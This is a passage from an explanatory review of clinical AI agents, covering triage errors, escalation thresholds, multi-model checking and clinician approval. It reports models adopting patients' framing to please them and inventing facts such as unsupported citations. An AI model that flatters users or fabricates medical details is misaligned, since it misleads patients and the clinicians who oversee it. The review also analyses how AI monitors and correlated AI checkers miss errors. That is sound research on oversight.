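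Results on classic emergencies are more encouraging. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital. The British health service's rule-based online checker referred one, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye, to a nurse by phone. Five cases are too few to rank the systems, but they show that older software under-triages too.

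### Inventing facts

Language models invent facts because they learn to produce likely text, which is not always true. An agent might invent a blood test the patient never had or a warning that is not in the cited guideline. Ye and colleagues describe studies in which models added unsupported details to summaries, and audits in which medical citations did not fully support the claims they were cited for. Searching for sources reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a model can find the right article and still mix in material from elsewhere.

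It is hard to know how often this happens in patient care, partly because of how researchers grade medical answers. NOHARM's grader compares a model's recommendations with a list of expert-rated actions. If the model recommends the right drug but also invents an allergy, it gets credit for the drug, and the allergy may match nothing on the list. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) also treats invented facts as a blind spot of medical evaluation.

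### Accepting the patient's framing

Patients often come with a theory about what is wrong, and a model may adopt it. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to training that rewards answers people prefer, since people tend to like agreement. In the ChatGPT Health test, some patients said a friend had told them it was nothing serious, and others mentioned a false alarm. In borderline cases, where two urgency levels were acceptable, such remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the new recommendations were still acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect in the clear-cut cases.

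In the replication, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with asthma symptoms to the emergency department in only 7 of 16 versions of the case, while GPT-5.2 did so in all 16. Claude's answers varied mostly among the versions in which someone had commented on the symptoms.

A patient's manner can affect an agent's answer, as can their theory of what is wrong. *BayesBench* (2026), which tested mostly small open models, found that alarming symptoms raised the models' estimates of urgency, but that the main failures came from combining the symptoms with the patient's style of communication. A reviewer should therefore be wary when a stoical patient gets a reassuring answer. Some users also manipulate agents deliberately, so a plausible request may rest on a false story.

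### Changing the answer when the wording changes

In an extreme example from a study described below, two members of the public sent a language model very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Models are sensitive to wording because they respond to every part of the text, even the medically irrelevant parts. NOHARM has ten variants of each of its 100 cases, with physician-approved changes that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated item of medical history. Every model did worse on the variants. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also found that strong models changed their triage recommendations after clinically irrelevant changes to a patient's text.

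The required answer format can have as large an effect. In a separate asthma experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the medical content the same and ran each model 25 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time in free text and never when it had to choose a letter. Both Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

Even reassuring information can cause a system to leave out a needed safety message. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the case included only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger, none of the responses displayed the link.

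Errors that depend on how a case is worded are hard for a reviewer to catch, because nothing in a single conversation shows that a slightly different sentence would have produced a different answer. The only way to find out is to run the case again in different words. A hospital can do this before it introduces an agent, but a clinician with a queue of cases usually cannot.

### Why a good model can do worse with a real patient

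Nearly all these tests supplied a case that somebody had already described. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when ordinary people have to describe the case themselves. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant read a medical scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

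| | Models alone, average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the scenario, and in seven of those the user supplied more later. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the whole scenario. Participants then lost some of what the models had told them. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, only a third of them correct, and participants were not very good at identifying the correct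 ones.

A doctor takes a history to turn a patient's own story into a case that can be diagnosed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between that story and a prepared case the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An agent tested on a complete history therefore skips much of the work it would have to do with a real patient.

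Simulated patients are not an adequate substitute for real people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the participants, and the model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Its results for each scenario did not predict how well real people named conditions. The headache and triage tests above relied largely on simulated conversations, which is a reason for some caution about their results.

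Bean's study is limited because its participants were not ill and its models date from 2024. Newer models know more, but *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that knowledge is not what current models lack for autonomous triage. The scores of late-2026 models in *KlinikeBench* (2026) are consistent with that view. To pass its strict test, a model must reach the right diagnosis, recommend a complete set of actions and ask every essential question. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 24.3%, although both scored above 80% on some of the benchmark's other measures. These benchmark results do not show how the models would perform with the people in Bean's study, but they give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

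### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. For ten steps at 98%, that is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so almost one case in five contains at least one error. For all ten steps to be right in 95% of cases, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Steps are independent if an error at one does not change the chance of an error at another. An agent's steps are often not independent. If an agent confuses two drugs with similar names at the second step, its checks of the dose, interactions and refill date may all be wrong too. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in the same 2% of patients and the other 98% have none. At the opposite extreme, no patient's case contains more than one error, so 20% of cases have an error and 80% have none. The 82% from the simple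 calculation is therefore close to the worst possible figure for ten steps that are each right 98% of the time.

Clustered errors affect fewer patients but are harder to spot. When every later step follows from the same wrong drug name, the dose, the interaction check and the explanation are all consistent with each other, so a reviewer looking for contradictions will find none.

The 98% may also be too high. Testers often check each step using correct inputs, whereas a working agent uses its own earlier output, which may be wrong. Memory can also carry a mistake into the next visit. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concluded from a systematic review that multi-step work, outside tools and memory may all increase the spread of errors, although only 12 of its 58 sources dealt with agents in the strict sense. However, later steps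 can also correct earlier errors, as when a pharmacy system rejects an impossible dose.

The same question arises when a second model checks the first. If each missed 10% of errors independently, only 1% would get past both, but if both missed the same errors, the second check would catch nothing more. Srirag and colleagues found that their six models agreed with each other more than with the correct answer, which suggests that a second model may miss many of the first one's errors. But in NOHARM, review by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than review by the same model, so different models' mistakes do not overlap completely. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

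### What the transcript can reveal

A reviewer usually sees the agent's transcript and summary first, and sometimes sees nothing else. How much these records help depends on the error.

| Error | Visible in the transcript | What else the reviewer may need |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted test or warning | The incomplete plan | Enough medical knowledge to notice the gap |
| Decision on missing information | The question the agent never asked | The answer, from the patient or the record |
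| Under-triage | Any warning signs the patient mentioned | An examination or measurements, if the patient mentioned none |
| Invented fact | The statement, and any contradiction of it | The health record or the cited source |
| Accepting the patient's framing | The patient's theory and the agent's agreement | Another account of the symptoms |
| Sensitivity to wording | One answer | A second run in different words |

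Omissions are hard to see because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. Wu and colleagues found that doctors using GPT-5.4 also left out many of its appropriate suggestions, so a human reviewer does not automatically add what is missing.

Suppose the agent in the apixaban case did ask about recent hospital stays, and the woman said no because she thought two nights on a ward did not count. The transcript would then contain the right question, a clear answer and a renewal that followed from both. The reviewer would need the hospital's discharge letter to find out about the bleed.

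## How a system decides which cases go to a clinician

The agent would save very little time if a clinician had to open the hospital record behind every renewal. Services that want to save more time let software pick out the cases a clinician should see. The software can use fixed rules, a measure of the model's uncertainty, or a second AI that checks the first.

| Method | What it takes in | What it produces | Where it fails |
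|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Drug names, test values, answers to set questions, a request for a person | Yes or no, with a stated reason | Dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, or that the agent's data omit |
| Uncertainty measure | The model's own output, often from several runs | A score, which a threshold turns into "keep" or "escalate" | Errors the model makes every time |
| Second AI | The case and the first agent's answer | A critique, a risk rating or a vote | Errors both systems make |

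### Fixed rules

A fixed rule names a condition that always sends the case to a clinician, such as an excluded drug, a red-flag symptom or a patient's request to speak to a person. Under Utah's proposed screening questions for apixaban, for example, any "yes" sends the case to a physician. A hospital can read, debate and test such rules before launch, and can later explain exactly why a case did or did not reach a doctor.

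It is hard to decide how broad these rules should be. A rule that excluded apixaban altogether would send the woman with the ulcer to a clinician, along with every patient whose renewal is routine. A rule about recent hospital stays would be better targeted, but it would work only if the agent learned of the stay. Kidney specialists have had a similar problem with older software. In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) write that fixed-threshold alerts often miss the context of a decision and add to alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to warnings because so many are unimportant.

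When a language model reads the input, applying a rule also depends on how the model interprets the patient's words. If a patient writes that her stools look like tar, the model has to recognise this as "black stools" before a rule about black stools can apply. The right to ask for a doctor mainly helps patients who suspect that something is wrong. If the agent has just told a patient that his chest pain is harmless, he has little reason to ask.

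### Coverage and selective risk

Rules cannot easily identify a case that is simply puzzling. For that, designers try to estimate how reliable each answer is, and let the agent decide only the cases that pass a set threshold. This is selective autonomy, and two numbers describe how well it works:

- Coverage is the share of all cases that the agent keeps.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it keeps.

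Neither means much alone, since an agent could reach a selective risk of zero by keeping one easy case a year.

The simplest way to find out whether a model is unsure is to let it decline to answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even highly accurate models often fail to abstain on uncertain medical questions. Adding an explicit "abstain" option helped more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt.

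In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT 50 synthetic cases, each at four stages of completeness. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 resulting situations, at least two models chose different actions, so a hospital that switches models may change which patients see a doctor.

Qwen was also given the same cases with only two options, deciding or abstaining. Its coverage was 68.5% and its selective risk about 23%. With the third option, coverage fell to 54% and selective risk rose to about 28%, whereas a hospital would want risk to fall with coverage. The third option prevented 14 of the 32 wrong decisions, but also 43 of the 105 correct ones. The sample is small, and the total number of wrong decisions barely changed.

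### The on-premise agent study

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues tested a numerical threshold in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026). "On-premise" means the hospital runs the model on its own computers, so patient records stay in the hospital. Their agent questioned a simulated patient, requested examination findings and test results from real, anonymised hospital records, and gave one diagnosis. The main test set had 551 cases covering seven conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs).

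The researchers compared several possible signs of a correct diagnosis, including the probability the model assigned to its own words and how rarely it used hedging words such as "possible". The best sign was consistency, or how similar the agent's diagnoses were when it repeated the case. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's probability. Explanations full of medical terms were no more likely to be right.

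The study's best-known figures are 90.04% accuracy overall, and 98.9% accuracy on the 49.4% of cases with a consistency score of at least 0.90. Both come from the same 551 cases, but from different models. Qwen-3.5 achieved the 90.04%, while the threshold test used GLM-4.5-Air, which diagnosed 499 cases correctly (90.6%). At the threshold, it kept 272 cases, of which three were wrong, and deferred 279, of which 49 were wrong. Scaled to 1,000 cases, the results are:

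| | Cases | Wrong diagnoses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 494 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Sent to a clinician | 506 | 89 | 17.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 94 | 9.4% |

Anyone who combined the two published percentages would expect about 94 errors among the deferred cases alone, slightly too many.

With the threshold, the agent still makes 94 mistakes, but 89 of them go to a clinician. If clinicians corrected all 89, five wrong diagnoses would remain, and if they missed a third, about 35 would.

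The 1.1% is also a rough estimate, because three errors in 272 cases are compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 3.2%. Some apparent errors came from the answer key. In one case, the agent consistently diagnosed an inflamed fatty tag on the bowel, which matched the radiology report, but the hospital's coding system had no code for that condition and the record listed diverticulitis. But every patient in the test set had one of seven conditions, and a real emergency department sees far more.

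### Why a consistent answer can be wrong

To measure consistency, Zhang and colleagues ran each case from start to finish five times. They used a sentence encoder, a small language program, to turn each final diagnosis into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then averaged the cosine similarity across all ten pairs of lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction.

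Suppose four runs produce "appendicitis" and one produces "diverticulitis", and the encoder rates the two terms as 0.5 similar. Six pairs score 1 and four score 0.5, for an average of 0.8. This is below the threshold of 0.90, so the case goes to a clinician. When one run differs from the other four, the system escalates the case unless the two diagnoses are at least 0.75 similar.

This works because a model with weak grounds for any one diagnosis tends to give different answers on different runs. It fails when every run gives the same wrong answer. On a harder set of published case reports, the agent repeatedly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to the agent accepting a familiar explanation without giving enough weight to the evidence against it.

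Research outside medicine suggests that this weakness is general. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer, but in all ten comparisons it also made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten repeated runs of the small models it examined. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that techniques for catching invented facts detect consistency rather than correctness.

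Missing information can also cause the same error on every run. In the apixaban case, every run would use the same dispensing record and the same "no" about hospital stays, so all five would probably result in renewal, giving a perfect score.

When Zhang and colleagues withheld the history from the simulated patient, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also fell sharply, but this may be because the simulated patient made up the missing history and could make up a different one on each run. A real patient who leaves out a hospital stay may well leave it out every time, so consistency might not fall in the same way.

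A real patient would also have to go through the interview five times. A clinic could conduct one interview and repeat only the diagnosis, but that would differ from the measure used in the study. Even with simulated patients, five runs used about five times as much computation as one.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Other models can check the case instead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system modelled on the way a nurse refers a case to a physician and a physician to a specialist. One program chooses the roles a case needs, such as pharmacist or cardiologist, and a router assigns each role to a tier:

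- Tier 1 screens for common problems and obvious risks.
- Tier 2 reviews the case within a specialty.
- Tier 3 handles complex, ambiguous or critical cases.

The "specialists" are general-purpose models instructed to play a role. Each one returns a risk rating, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. A case moves up if any agent in the tier recommends it or if the tier's agents agree to escalate, but the next tier can reject the escalation. Tier 2 accepted 85% of the escalations it received, and Tier 3 accepted 70%. A final agent combines the opinions into a decision, and the system can also request a human.

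The system requested a clinician's review more often when the last agent was confident, mostly in cases it had rated as high or critical risk. A case can need review because the answer is uncertain or because a mistake would cause serious harm, and a consistency threshold accounts only for uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues compared the system with ten alternatives, from a single model to groups of models that vote or debate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the results on four benchmarks were:

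| Benchmark | What it tests | Best alternative | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Appropriate answers to medical prompts written to expose faults | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Medical Triage | Allocating care according to a given ethical principle | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resisting harmful requests that use misleading images | 89.2% | 90.3% |

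The largest gain, 8.2 percentage points, was on red teaming with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Results on a fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, are hard to interpret because the paper says lower scores are safer but counts the system's higher score as an improvement. Several gains are small compared with the variation between runs. More importantly, none of these benchmarks measures whether the system escalates the right patients.

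In the clinician study, six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios and then reviewed how the system had handled each one. The system alone was right in 8 of the 20 (40%). With the doctors' feedback it was right in 12 (60%), including all 8 it had originally got right. The doctors averaged 51.8% by themselves, which was better than the system alone but worse than the system with their feedback. They agreed moderately well on how necessary human oversight had been, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks.

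### Do AI checkers share the same blind spots?

Because language models learn from similar text in similar ways, a second model may miss many of the first one's errors, as the triage tests above suggested. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own system, particularly when its agents share an underlying model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much overlapping errors matter among AI judges in general. If the errors of *n* judges have an average pairwise correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula makes them equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The paper found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five.

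A better model or a different vendor may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Using a different kind of AI may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built another way.

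There is less clinical evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues let their agent consult a critic based on MedGemma, a medical language model, before it submitted a diagnosis. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it. Having a model check its own work may be even worse. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce an output and then judge it. The models that agreed most with their own outputs were also more prone to physician-confirmed clinical mistakes.

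The objection is a good reason not to count AI votes as independent opinions, but AI checking can still help because the overlap is only partial. As with human reviewers, the information available to the checker may matter more than how capable it is.

### Where to set the threshold

A lenient threshold causes missed escalations, where no clinician sees a wrong decision, while a strict one overloads clinicians with cases the agent got right. At the 0.90 threshold, 230 of the 279 deferred diagnoses were correct, so a reviewer would find an error in about one case in six. That threshold defers 506 of every 1,000 cases, which would take 42 hours to review at five minutes each.

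Catching each additional error also tends to require sending more cases to clinicians than the last one did. At the same threshold, increasing the runs per case from three to five sent 13 more cases to clinicians and left four fewer errors in the cases the agent handled. Increasing the runs from five to ten sent another 17 cases and removed only two more errors. No threshold that Zhang and colleagues tried on these cases removed every error.

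Eight extra reviews would be worth doing to catch one missed pulmonary embolism, but not to catch a slightly wrong hay fever prescription. A consistency score does not reflect this difference in severity, so it makes sense to apply rules about severity first and use the score threshold only for the remaining cases.

A threshold tuned on one hospital's old records may also fail elsewhere. The 551 cases came from a single American hospital. On the published case reports, which covered ten specialty groups, the best result with another model was 89.9% accuracy at 32% coverage, a selective risk of about 10% and roughly nine times the earlier figure. Results can be steadier within one specialty. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), an epilepsy prescribing system reached 94% accuracy at 33% coverage in one group of patients and 96% at 40% in another.

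Old records contain only the tests that doctors chose to order, so an agent working from them benefits from clinical judgement it might lack when working alone. Its patients may also differ from those in the records. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy in older age groups, so a threshold that looks safe on average could be less safe for the patients most likely to be seriously ill.

At a threshold of 0.85, replacing the sentence encoder raised the share of cases the agent kept from 62.6% to 73.9% without improving its accuracy on them. A hospital therefore needs to set the threshold using its own recent patients and software version, and retest it after every update. Clinicians also need to review a sample of the cases the agent keeps, because its consistent errors never reach the escalation queue.

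## Why a clinician's approval can fail as a check

Sending the right cases to a clinician helps only if the clinician notices the errors in them. Several groups have tested this and found that a doctor can read a bad decision and still approve it.

### A system designed for approval

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot that cannot give a patient advice until a doctor approves it.

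The agent interviews the patient by text, first taking a broad history and then asking narrower questions to test its list of possible diagnoses. A second program screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, the agent said it could not discuss specific possibilities.

After the interview, the agent writes a note with the history, any measurements the patient reported, its proposed diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later opens both alongside the full transcript and can edit the note and message but not the transcript. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This is prior review, which Vedadi and colleagues place at Level I of the American Medical Association's scale.

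To test the agent, patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with the agent, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like the agent, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians rated the results.

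| | Agent | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

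The agent did well, but the reviewers' edits improved its diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The raters also thought that in 43.3% of cases the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately.

In the reviewers' defense, they had no training in the task and could not contact the patient directly, and the raters may have disagreed with them about what a good note looks like. The agent's diagnoses also started out better, which left less room to improve them. The reviewers consistently corrected facts that the agent had invented or misremembered, which is a large part of what a hospital would want from them.

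Review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could handle five patients in the time three used to take. This is a useful gain, but far short of the thousands of extra patients Doctronic's co-founder has suggested. The agent's notes took slightly longer to review than human-written notes, probably because they were wordier. Physicians interviewed afterwards found editing them mentally demanding.

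The human interviewers were doing an unfamiliar job, so the table is a poor guide to how they perform in a clinic. Google's parent company also funded the study.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence or one's own judgement should overrule it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured it in mid-2025 by planting errors in advice from ChatGPT-4o.

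All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half received ChatGPT's unmodified advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All of them could consult the advice or ignore it.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
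|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which the second group also got good advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a faulty answer was probably larger.

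Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none, but other research suggests it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, while incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

Clinicians can come to trust an AI system quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A clinical agent that is right 98% of the time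 will often give a reviewer many more than ten correct answers in a row.

### Anchoring on a convincing draft

A reviewer who starts from a finished draft may also anchor on it, which means settling on the first answer and adjusting it too little. The draft may also be persuasive because language models write confidently even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent prose makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said they would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer, but three participants recalled cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by one.

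An AI's explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Citations can mislead too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong:

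- When the doctor thought that none of the sources supported the AI, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions.
- When the doctor thought that at least one source did support it, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the second group of questions may simply have been harder. Still, carefully checking the sources can lead a doctor to the wrong answer when they appear to support it.

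Two studies are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of image-reading software, which is not a language model. Harm from adopting a wrong AI answer occurred in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is low mainly because the software was wrong only 120 times. Harm occurred in one in ten of those 120 cases, which is still much better than the mammogram readers' result.

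The other study, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is a trial with real patients. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But similarity on average is little evidence of what physicians do in the rare case when the chatbot is wrong. These physicians also took histories and examined patients themselves, whereas a doctor who approves an agent's renewals may never meet the patient.

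### Twenty hours of work in two

Suppose an agent makes 400 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 clinician hours, but the clinic assigns one clinician to the job for two hours a day.

The clinician can review 40 decisions properly and leave 360. Under prior review, those 360 patients have to wait, and after five days the backlog is 1,800. Or the clinician can approve all 400 at 18 seconds each, and the clinic's records would show that a doctor had reviewed every decision. In 18 seconds a doctor can read a short summary and click a button, but usually cannot open a discharge letter or phone anyone. That doctor may also be blamed if a patient is harmed.

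Under retrospective review, patients don't wait in a queue, but 360 of the 400 daily decisions take effect without anyone ever reading them. If eight of the 400 contain a dangerous error, a random sample of 40 will include fewer than one of them on average, and none on about 43% of days. Choosing the riskiest cases for review improves the odds, if the software can recognise them.

Three minutes may be too little time for anything harder than a renewal. In a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians with AI help spent more than ten minutes on each diagnostic case. At that pace, a clinician could get through about 11 cases in two hours.

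Missing information is more dangerous when a clinician has little time. If the hospital record that mentions the apixaban patient's ulcer requires a separate login, a clinician with 399 other decisions to approve has a strong reason not to look. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

### Losing the skill to disagree

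A reviewer also has to be able to do the task. Clinicians who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice making the decisions themselves, and after some years they may become worse at spotting its mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres began routinely using AI to detect growths in late 2021. The researchers examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after that change.

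Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The confidence interval for this drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The association remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes over the same months, such as a different mix of patients or busier doctors. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk speculated that overreliance on AI caused part of it. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as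 a reassuring sign that doctors keep learning when they use such software.

The colonoscopy software marks suspicious spots on a live image, whereas a clinical agent produces a finished plan. It is hard to know whether reviewing such plans would erode skill faster or more slowly than using the software does. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to measure how well reviewers decide without the agent, starting before they switch it on.

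### Four remedies

If a clinician has to record a decision before seeing the agent's, the agent cannot influence that first judgement. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after forming their own. Clinicians who formed their own opinion first scored 75% alone and 82% after reading the AI's. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%, but they did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

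So judging first did not make clinicians more accurate. But the researchers planted no errors, and a study in which most of the advice is good can show little about a safeguard against bad advice. Chanda's study is a harder test because all of its doctors answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. An independent first answer is therefore weak protection by itself. It does record what the clinician thought, so a hospital can check how often the agent changes doctors' minds and whether it should.

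The AI also has to reach its answer independently of the clinician. In Everett's study, clinicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that the AI drew on those answers even though it had been told to analyse the case by itself first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern. The agent should finish its draft before it receives the clinician's answer, and the screen should hide that draft until the clinician has answered.

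This remedy takes a lot of the clinician's time, since they have to do the whole task. It makes more sense for a sample of cases, or for the most dangerous ones, than for all 400.

A hospital can add deliberately faulty drafts to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as the software keeps any they approve from reaching a patient or pharmacy. The Pakistani trial shows that planted errors can reveal a weakness that remains after training. It did not test whether planting errors regularly makes reviewers more attentive.

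The method needs a fair number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches seven out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Planting ten a day would use up a quarter of the 40 proper reviews in the example above, so a clinic would probably spread them over weeks.

Two hours of review at three minutes per decision caps the workload at 40 decisions. A clinic that needs more has to pay for more hours, let the agent handle fewer cases, or acknowledge that nobody reviews the rest. The Pakistani trial's registry entry, which Veeva reproduces, lists fatigue and pressure for efficiency among the possible causes of automation bias, and a cap would address both. A proper review requires enough time, but having that time doesn't guarantee one. The physicians in that trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still accepted wrong answers.

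One remedy is to show reviewers the raw record. The ten physicians who helped design guardrailed AMIE's review screen all wanted easy access to the transcript of the patient's conversation. In one note, the agent overlooked pain in the patient's upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could catch that by comparing the note with the transcript. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends that clinicians check an agent's output against the health record. The researchers did not test this proposal, but it is the only one of the four remedies that could reveal the apixaban patient's ulcer.

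More material takes longer to read, and Vedadi's reviewers already found long notes tiring. For a blood thinner, the screen could show recent discharge letters and laboratory results beside the draft, with the rest a click away. The hospital should choose those documents by a fixed rule. If the agent chooses them, the reviewer sees only what the agent selected as relevant, and Chanda's results show how persuasive such a selection can be.

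### When the AI is better than its reviewer

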